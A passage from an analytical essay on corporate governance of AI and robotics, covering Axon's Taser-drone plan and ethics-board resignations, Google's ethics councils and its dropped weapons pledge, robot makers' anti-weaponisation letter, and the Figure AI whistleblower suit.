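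Some members also feared that distance would change how officers behave, since an officer who sees a person only as a figure on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them. American courts judge whether force was reasonable partly from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, who may be afraid. An officer operating a drone from a safe place has less to fear, so the rules for handheld Tasers might permit too much force if applied to drones.

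Whether the drone would reduce violence depended on what officers would otherwise have done. It saves lives if it replaces a gun, but it adds violence if it replaces a conversation. Axon paid for a review of the research on ordinary Tasers, which found only three studies that could say anything about cause and effect:

- In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no fall in the use of firearms. Incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
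- In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and higher levels of force, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.
- In the United Kingdom, shifts that included officers with Tasers used force 23% more often. The researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random, so the more aggressive officers may have signed up for them first.

None of this is good evidence that a Taser drone would replace many guns, but Axon was more optimistic. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* quotes the company's reply to a shareholder proposal, which estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings. Axon thought a better handheld Taser with a longer range could prevent around 40%, and the two together up to 72%. On those figures, the drone would add at most 32 percentage points to the handheld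 Taser's 40%. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

Both sides of the board worried about competitors. If Axon entered the market first with strict safeguards, it could set a standard that customers and lawmakers would expect others to meet. But it might also make armed police drones seem normal and encourage rivals to sell cheaper ones with fewer limits, which would pressure Axon to loosen its own safeguards. This is the race described in the two-firm example, except that Axon could avoid starting it.

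Much of the majority's case was about what would follow a successful pilot. The board had designed the trial for an ideal agency, but the United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. A pilot in a few well-run forces could still have supplied the evidence that the three studies lacked, by showing whether officers used the drone instead of a gun or instead of talking. But it could not have shown how a badly run agency would behave, and a success would have made it harder for Axon to turn such agencies away.

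### The school announcement

Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On the night of 31 May, Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, called an emergency meeting. An Axon employee had emailed him that the company would develop Taser drones after all and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman repeatedly urged Axon not to go ahead.

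Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote. The press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words in. Axon might mount the drones in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly one towards the attacker using cameras around the building. Smith had imagined something similar in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, in which software listens for gunfire at a daycare centre and launches a drone within a second.

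The board had talked briefly about school shootings but had never evaluated the drone for that purpose or designed safeguards for it. The plan also differed from the pilot. The board had wanted an officer on the scene, but Axon now proposed a remote operator and a network of cameras that would watch children every day in case of an attack that almost no school will ever experience. Members feared that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor offences. They also pointed out that attackers often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and that a drone cannot open a door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors to let the drone through.

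Nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They had accepted that their role was only advisory, and had expected that Axon might run a police pilot against their advice. But they could not accept that it had rushed into a much broader plan without the consultation it had promised. At least one of the nine had supported the pilot, since only eight members had voted against it.

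Axon announced on 5 June that it was pausing the project to consult more widely. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations. The ethics board's vote had not stopped the company, but within days of announcing the project, Axon faced public criticism and lost most of the board.

### Smith's defence

Smith gave his side in a statement to Protocol and a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He agreed that many questions about safety and fairness remained open and said he had gone public to discuss them with more people. He said the drone was still an idea, not a product, and that the board would have a say. He denied that Axon was trying to profit from the shooting, saying there were much easier ways to make money. He explained his haste by saying, "I'm done waiting for politicians to solve this problem."

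He also explained why he had never given the board governing rights. Axon makes tools for the police, and he wanted the board to offer views sceptical of the police. If the board could govern the company, he said, he would have to appoint more people who favoured the police, which would defeat its purpose. He pointed out that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone.

This is a serious argument, because a company can weaken a binding board through its appointments. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. If Smith had replaced three of the opponents with supporters, the vote would have been seven to five in favour, so he could have made the board binding and still got the answer he wanted. Because he kept it advisory, he at least heard objections from people he might not otherwise have appointed.

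But the argument does not explain why Smith gave the board only two days. An advisory board is useful only if the company consults it before deciding. Smith's point that there was no product yet is also a weak defense, because Axon had promised to discuss risky technologies with the board when it was considering them, not only before launching them. Danielle Citron, a law professor who resigned from the board, told Protocol that she believed Smith truly wanted fewer people to die from bullets. If she is right, the case is more worrying for other companies, because good intentions did not stop him from bypassing the board.

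### A new council and a larger drone business

In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. It advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon describes it as independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on the company's website. The old board's reports were no longer there either. Axon would not say directly whether the council was advising it on armed drones.

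Axon continued the project after the pause. In April 2023, it still saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, though it called the idea an early concept. In July, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground vehicles, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones, but Axon defended them as a way to save lives. In September 2023, Axon told The Markup that it had no such product for sale and that interest was highest among public safety agencies.

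Axon had also been building a business in unarmed drones, which the board's vote did not cover. In March 2021, more than a year before the vote, it became a reseller for Skydio, an American maker of self-flying drones (Axon, 2021). In 2024 it agreed to buy Dedrone, whose technology detects and counters hostile drones (Axon, 2024), and it completed the purchase later that year.

The largest deal came on 5 November 2026, when Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio. This will raise its stake to about 37% (Tripathy, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio*). Axon will also become the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. Police mainly use the drones to see what is happening before officers arrive. According to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, Axon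 claims that priority response times have fallen by as much as 65% at agencies using the system, but it did not explain how it measured this.

The deal doesn't commit Axon to arming the drones. But the company now has far more drone expertise and many more drone customers than in 2022, so it could probably develop and sell an armed version more quickly.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon's restriction on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras. The software compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another of 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. About 50 officers took part, in daylight only, and received no alerts about matches. Trained staff reviewed the results later, the Associated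 Press (2025) reported.

Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that police kept asking for it. Some of his safeguards closely resemble what the old board had recommended. A human must check every match, and Axon sets the system to miss some people on the list to avoid identifying the wrong person. He also said the company was proceeding with insights from its new advisory council.

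Other conditions the board set in 2019 remained unmet, or at least unproven. The board had wanted the technology to work equally well for all groups, but Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had opposed products that customers could fully customise, and under Smith's principles each agency draws up its own watch list. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its tests. He thought a pilot was a great idea, but criticised this one because it lacked transparency and elected lawmakers had not debated it.

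The trial has produced no published evidence that would settle the disagreement. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026, the chair of the city's police commission still expected the police to issue a report before taking any further action. Alberta's privacy commissioner had warned at the start that she had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need her approval.

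### Another company puts drones in schools

In autumn 2026, Deltona High School in Florida became the first American school to install drones for confronting an attacker. They come from Mithril Defense, a Texas company that calls the system Campus Guardian Angel. Staff raise the alarm through an app or panic button, and pilots in Austin fly the nearest drones towards the threat. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram a person at up to 60 miles per hour. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate them within 60, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026).

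Humans fly Mithril's drones. The company told Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that AI does not operate them, which its staff say people find reassuring. The case therefore offers little evidence about autonomy, but a good deal about whether one company's restraint can keep a weapon out of schools. Axon's board had no power over Mithril, which developed a similar idea after the same shooting in Uvalde.

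Mithril's system meets one of the conditions the Axon board set for police drones, because Florida's legislature funded the pilot program, with $557,000 for three school districts. It fails others because its pilots may be a thousand miles from the school and, although the company says it will ask local police for permission to use force, it won't wait for an answer in an emergency. Justin Marston, its chief executive, concedes that the drones cannot break through doors, which was one of the Axon board's objections in 2022, and that an attacker could shoot them down.

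No school has used the drones in a real shooting, and in October they were not yet operational in at least five of the participating schools. In Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, Kenneth Trump, who heads a school security consultancy, says he sees a high risk of unintended consequences. The drones might also make pupils more anxious. Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools install even though they also teach children not to start fires. Smith had used the same comparison for Axon's drones.

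### What the board achieved, and what it cost Axon

The tool for collecting social media posts, which Axon discontinued, is the clearest example of something the board prevented. The board also delayed face recognition on Axon's body cameras by about six years. That gave the technology time to improve, though Axon has not published the tests that would show by how much.

The ethics board's effect on the Taser drone is harder to judge. Axon had shipped none by September 2023, but in 2022 it had promised only a working demonstration within a year, so engineering problems or weak demand could have delayed the product anyway. The resignations almost certainly stopped Axon from promoting the school plan at full speed in the summer of 2022. If the members had stayed and only published their objections, Axon would have had less reason to pause.

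The pause had no visible effect on Axon's sales. In 2023 the company expected revenue of more than $1.5 billion, and Smith was aiming for $2 billion by 2025. Goldstein's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company* reports that sales rose 39% to $797 million in the last quarter of 2025, and that bookings for the whole year reached $7.4 billion. These figures don't measure what Axon would have earned with an armed drone, but Mithril's prices give a rough idea. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that Mithril charges about $20,000 a year for a school of 80,000 square feet. A thousand such schools would bring in $20 million a year, or 1% of Smith's revenue target for 2025. Police sales might have been worth more, but nobody has published an estimate.

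Axon does not seem to have lost much business by keeping face recognition off its body cameras either. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, can also add the technology but has chosen not to use it to proactively identify people, so police who wanted that could not get it by switching to Motorola. In 2024, Axon beat Motorola to a contract for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's body cameras.

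Axon's shares fell by about 14% on the day of the Skydio announcement in November 2026, but the company had also missed profit estimates and lowered its forecast for revenue growth. Axon said it lowered the forecast because it no longer counted three federal projects, worth about $130 million, for Dedrone's anti-drone equipment.

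## Google's ethics boards and its rule against weapons

Axon's ethics board published its votes and reasons, but outsiders do not even know who sat on Google's first ethics board. Google later adopted a written rule against weapons that lasted more than six years. It also announced an outside council, which lasted nine days.

### The board DeepMind asked for

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported £400 million. Google confirmed the purchase, but most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's ethics board comes from press reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* described the board at the time as part of the deal. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* cited a magazine profile that described Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as still setting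 it up. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, a 2017 Guardian article, reported that the board had become known through a leak.

Google was also buying robot makers. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) pointed to seven purchases in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. They asked what had worried DeepMind enough that it insisted on an ethics board, though they allowed that the DeepMind deal might only be about better search results. Three years later, DeepMind still would not name the board's members or confirm that they had met.

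The boldest claim about the board's powers comes from *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. According to the article, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's money and computing power without DeepMind losing control. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind created. AGI is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The magazine's source for the agreement was an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and the text is not public.

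If the account is accurate, the board had great power that it might never get to use, because it would control AGI but not necessarily a robot or a drone that fell short of it. Someone would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and a company could keep the board out by never calling a system AGI. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both parties to the agreement, so it could probably have changed the terms unless an outsider had the right to enforce them.

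DeepMind's founders evidently wanted something firmer. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal report, again based on unnamed sources. Among other ideas, the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks with Google had ended. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications.

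In April 2023, Google tied DeepMind more closely to the rest of the company by merging it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind competitors. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

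### Project Maven and the 2018 rule

Google's written rule against weapons came out of a staff protest. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* explains that Google had been supplying AI expertise to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The software interpreted video but did not control drones or weapons, so its role was only advisory. But an analyst who finds a vehicle in drone footage may be helping someone else to attack it, and many employees did not want to contribute to that.

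About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google did not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published a set of AI Principles. A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

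When Google announced the rule, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

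### The outside council

The principles left many cases open, and Google wanted outside advice on them. On 26 March 2019, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). He named eight members, who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as face recognition and fairness. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. Walker did not offer the council a veto or the right to see particular products before launch.

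The members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a startup working on automation in energy and defence. According to Google (2019), she had earlier managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military surveillance drone. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Google employees petitioned for James's removal because of her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Gibbens's appointment was also awkward because it came less than a year after the dispute over Maven. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council. Google closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting, and Walker added a note to his announcement saying the council could not function as intended "in the current environment".

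Google had chosen all eight members of the council itself and announced them as a finished list. The council had not yet given any advice, so critics could judge it only by its membership, and its defenders had no record to cite. Axon's board was also distrusted from the start, but mainly by civil rights groups outside the company, whereas Google's council had lost the trust of the employees who would have had to bring it problems and carry out its advice.

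Google could probably have avoided some of this by consulting staff first, or by letting a few initial members help choose the others. Once the list was public, removing James would have angered conservatives, and keeping her might have led more members to leave. Closing the council was easier because it had no contract, no independent budget and no work in progress. But the protesters also lost a group of outsiders who might have questioned the next project like Maven.

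### Google drops the rule

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They wanted democracies to lead in AI, and they wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security. They also argued that the principles needed updating because the technology had changed since 2018.

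Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). An employee who could once object to a project simply because it was a weapon now has to show that the oversight is inadequate, and Google decides what is adequate.

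The competitive argument has some force. If rivals will sell the same technology to the same armed forces, a supplier that refuses loses the sale without preventing the use. A government might also reasonably worry about relying on whichever companies are willing to help it. But the argument is a much weaker explanation for removing the surveillance clause, which only excluded surveillance that violated international norms. A democracy guided by human rights should not need that kind of surveillance. Google could reply that the new text still refers to international law, though it says only that Google's oversight should align with it.

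The American privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise and that the vague new language allowed military and surveillance uses. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that Google acted to please the new administration.

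### Military work after the rule

By December 2025, the Pentagon had a staff platform built on Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon with Gemini agents for unclassified work. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. It became one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), while Anthropic had refused similar terms.

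According to press accounts, Google's contract with the Pentagon says its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that appropriate oversight need not mean a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters on request.

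More than 600 employees had signed a letter against classified work. They argued that Google could not know how its technology was being used on a classified network, so refusing the work was the only sure safeguard, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. This practical objection applies to any use restriction on such a network, however it is worded, because the isolation that protects government secrets also prevents the supplier from checking how its technology is used.

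Staff pressure failed in 2026, although it had worked in 2018. Fewer people signed this time, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so a refusal would have looked more damaging to Google and less effective. The money at stake was modest for a company of Google's size. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters figure of up to $200 million for each such deal, about 1.5% of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion AI budget for the year. Google may have cared more about later contracts or its relations with the government.

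Google lost some staff over the decision. A director left in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, that nobody evaluated a framework he proposed, and that Hassabis later said the AI Principles "haven't changed". Hassabis's claim is hard to defend if it refers to the 2018 text.

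### The councils that review releases now

Google's current review bodies are made up of insiders. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the unit's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility. The council checks research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams working on them. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

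The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of a new model, then test results from a group outside the development team. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier model, says the council then informs release decisions. A separate body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, has the power to approve a model, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term questions.

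Unlike the 2019 council, these groups have a regular role in product development, so they learn about a model while engineers can still change it. But every member whose position Google has described works for the company or sits on its parent's board. A forum that approves models may also have no say when Google offers an approved model to a new customer, as it did with the Pentagon.

### How Google limits its robot models

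Google gives AI its most direct physical access through Gemini Robotics, a family of models for controlling robots. The council and a responsible development team helped identify the risks of the first version, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). In July 2026, Google introduced a second generation that can control a humanoid robot's whole body, so the robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) thanks the council among the teams that contributed. Google does not publish the council's advice, so outsiders cannot tell what it changed.

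The company releases the models in stages. Any developer can use the reasoning model, which plans tasks and instructs other software, but only selected partners can use the two models that turn instructions into movement. Limiting access is especially important for the one that runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection, because Google would find it hard to withdraw a copy from a customer who misused it.

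Google also restricts how customers may use its models. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's fact sheet for the reasoning model, forbids safety-critical uses in healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. If Google enforces this rule, it gives up some valuable customers for now. The rule also shifts responsibility to the buyer, who has to judge whether a warehouse with people in it counts as safety-critical.

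The technical safeguards are layered. The reasoning model can refuse an unsafe action or ask a person for help, while simpler controllers are supposed to prevent collisions and limit force. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that in the company's tests, the model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and restarted it only after the area was clear. That is useful, but a company's own tests cannot cover every robot a customer might connect. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that the previous generation's stopping feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which covers the model that runs on the robot, adds that evaluators mainly tested standing robots with two arms, so the risks of robots that move around fall outside its scope.

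### Dissolving a board and rewriting a rule

The rule against weapons outlasted the outside council by almost six years, partly because it had no members. Employees could not discredit it by objecting to a person, and it applied without a meeting. It was also public, so when Google deleted it, reporters could compare the old and new texts within a day. Hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed if the DeepMind board stopped meeting or never started.

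A rule still needs someone to interpret it. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether Maven's software for analysing drone footage is part of a weapon. A board can settle such cases and deal with products that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its rules. But a board that applies the company's principles becomes weaker when the company weakens them. Before February 2025, a member of the Responsibility and Safety Council could cite an explicit ban when opposing a weapon. Google removed the ban that month, so members lost that argument even though none of them had been replaced.

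Google could make its ethics boards and its weapons ban harder to undo by giving someone it does not control the right to object, for instance through a contract with an independent organisation. A promise to give notice before changing a rule would be easier to obtain but might achieve little. With a year's notice, the weapons ban would still have ended in February 2026, two months before Google signed the classified agreement.

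## Robot makers: a pledge against weapons and a dispute over humanoid safety

Boston Dynamics and Figure AI took different approaches to robot safety, neither of which involved an ethics board. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 but no longer owned it on 6 October 2022, when Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots. Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, hired a safety engineer, Robert Gruendel, to make its products safer. He is now suing the company, which he says fired him for his warnings.

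### The open letter

The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The Robot Report explained that they acted after videos showed people turning commercial robots into weapons, including robots from some of the signatories. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that society would accept the technology only if people could trust it.

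Boston Dynamics announced the main commitment: "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (Fortune, 2022). The companies also promised not to weaponize their robotics software or support anyone else who armed the robots. According to *Not Weaponizing Robots* (Liarokapis, 2022), they would try to make sure their customers did not arm the robots either.

The promise about customers is a use restriction, and it is much harder to keep than the promise about the companies' own conduct, because a robot that can carry a heavy camera on its back can also carry a rifle. The maker cannot remove that ability without making the robot less useful for ordinary work.

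The signatories worried specifically about robots that are "widely available to the public". A company that designed a robot for soldiers alone could argue that the robot was neither widely available nor general-purpose. The signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, and they did not promise to refuse armed forces or the police as customers. Boston Dynamics still supports using its four-legged robot, Spot, to inspect unexploded bombs and suspicious packages, according to Robotics & Automation News (2022).

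The companies created no body to check compliance and agreed on no penalty for violations. As in the two-firm example, such a promise is fragile if a company can profit by breaking it, and here a violator would risk little more than its reputation. The signatories seem to have understood this, because they also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of the robots. They invited every other developer, researcher and user in robotics to make a similar pledge.

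### Unitree's robots with rifles

In May 2024, China's army showed a remotely controlled robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. In a video from the state broadcaster CCTV, a soldier said the robot could replace human members of a unit in finding and striking the enemy, CNN (2024) reported. Unitree's brand name was clearly visible on the robot, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*.

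Unitree denied supplying its products to the Chinese army, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint (2024). *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* reports that the company also said the video surprised it. This could well be true, since the weapon looked like a conventional rifle bolted onto a consumer product, and the army could have bought the robot through a reseller. In that case, Unitree would have kept its promise not to arm robots itself. It had also promised to try to prevent customers from arming them, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had not tried.

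Another Chinese military video is titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to the research firm Kharon, it shows a robot with the logo of Unitree's Go2 model firing a rifle at a target. Kharon concluded that Unitree has become entangled in China's military ambitions, although the company publicly emphasises civilian uses. The first video might have surprised Unitree, but after the second it could hardly claim it had no reason to expect such use.

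Unitree could, for example, require resellers to identify their buyers, or refuse software updates to robots that someone has armed. Both measures would reduce its sales somewhat and would probably not stop a determined army. As a Chinese company, Unitree may also have little freedom to criticise China's armed forces. The letter gave the other five signatories no right to inspect Unitree's sales records or make it change its practices.

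Some footage that people share is much weaker evidence than these two videos. DW investigated a viral clip of a dozen humanoid robots firing machine guns in front of a snowy mountain. Some users presented it as a Chinese military drill and others as a demonstration of Unitree's robots.

### What the signatories may have given up

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign the letter. A year before it appeared, the gun maker SWORD International had exhibited a rifle mounted on one of Ghost's robots at a US Army convention. Because Ghost had not signed, it was free to enter the market for armed robots, which the signatories had given up.

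In July 2024, the South Korean defence company LIG Nex1 bought 60% of Ghost for $240 million, which valued the whole company at $400 million (Ghost Robotics, 2024). KED Global's *LIG Nex1 to buy quadruped robot maker Ghost Robotics for $240 mn* had forecast annual sales of more than $40 million and described Ghost as profitable. LIG Nex1 therefore valued Ghost at up to ten times its forecast annual sales, presumably because it expected the business to grow.

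At most part of the $400 million is the price of refusing to arm robots. Houlihan Lokey (2024), which advised Ghost on the sale, described robots that carry out remote sensing and manipulation for defence, security and industrial customers. The signatories could sell robots for the same work without breaking their pledge. If armed robots accounted for a quarter of Ghost's sales, which is a guess and probably a generous one, the signatories would have been giving up about $10 million a year between them, assuming they could have won all of that business.

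No signatory appears to have published an estimate of lost sales. Some may have gained customers who would not want an arms maker's robot in their building, which was roughly Playter's argument about trust. The pledge probably cost signatories few sales in 2022, when few customers wanted to buy an armed robot. It would cost them more if armies began to order armed robots in large numbers.

### Humanoids for the armed forces

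By 2026, some robot makers were preparing for that market. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, wants its humanoid robots to fight. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, imagines sending them into a building to reach a target instead of bombing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. In October, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reported on the army's interest in the technology.

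Foundation's robots have so far done support work. In February 2026, the company sent two to Ukraine for supply runs and reconnaissance. No humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. The Next Web reported in another article that the robots carried about 44 pounds, were not waterproof and lacked the battery life for long deployments. Foundation was aiming for front-line use with the US military within 12 to 18 months.

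Pathak has said tests with weapons could begin in 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*. The current plan requires human approval before a robot uses a weapon, while software may handle movement, navigation and object recognition (24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*). As with Axon's drone, the value of this approval depends on how much the operator can see and how long they have to decide.

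Foundation has about $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The contracts cover inspection, logistics and weapons handling, and do not include orders for a fleet. The company has deployed around ten robots, which it leases for $100,000 a year each. Those leases would bring in at most about $1 million a year, so government research is probably far more important to its finances.

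A signatory of the 2022 letter could have accepted the inspection and logistics work. It is less clear whether it could have accepted the work that involved handling weapons. The signatories worried about people adding weapons to robots, but a humanoid with good enough hands could pick up a soldier's rifle without any change to its body. Training would turn it into an armed robot, so the promise about software may matter more for humanoids than the promise about hardware.

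Foundation's plans deserve some scepticism. It once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, a goal Pathak now calls "pretty ambitious". In December, Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) reported that co-founder Michael LeBlanc was suing the company and Pathak. LeBlanc alleges that he lost his job after raising concerns about missed payroll and the purchase of a $4.6 million home.

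Trade policy may affect robot makers' sales more than the pledge does. In July 2026, the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, partly to secure a domestic supply of robots for the battlefield. A robot now counts as foreign unless domestic components make up more than 65% of its total cost. Unitree may therefore lose American customers for its new humanoids even if it keeps the pledge, and American makers will face less competition whether or not they made the pledge.

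### Gruendel's case against Figure

Unarmed robots can also injure people, and Gruendel's job at Figure was to prevent that. He had more than 20 years of experience in robot safety and had worked at Amazon. He started at Figure in October 2024 and became its head of product safety. On 21 November 2025, he sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The following account comes from journalists' reports of his complaint. Figure says his claims are false.

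Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he also says a vice president told him the company would not follow his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

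In early 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel says that he wrote another plan and held a meeting about it, and that Adcock skipped the meeting and then ignored a shorter version of the plan. Figure was more enthusiastic about safety in public. While Gruendel worked there, it announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, which would test how well its robots kept their balance and recognised people and animals (heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*).

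The most serious allegation about money concerns a safety plan that Gruendel presented to prospective investors in the summer of 2025. Futurism reported that he says the plan helped persuade them to invest, and that Edelberg then gutted it, although the company had treated it as "unchangeable". Thubron writes in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that the alleged cuts came in the same month that Figure closed a large investment round. Gruendel says he warned that people could interpret this as fraud.

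If he is right, the safety plan was useful while Figure was raising money and mainly an expense afterwards. The round valued the company at $39 billion, so even a small effect on investors' confidence could have been worth far more than a safety engineer's salary. But companies also change engineering plans for ordinary reasons. A court would need to know what Figure told the investors, how firmly it committed to the plan, and whether it told them about the changes.

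### The impact tests and the dismissal

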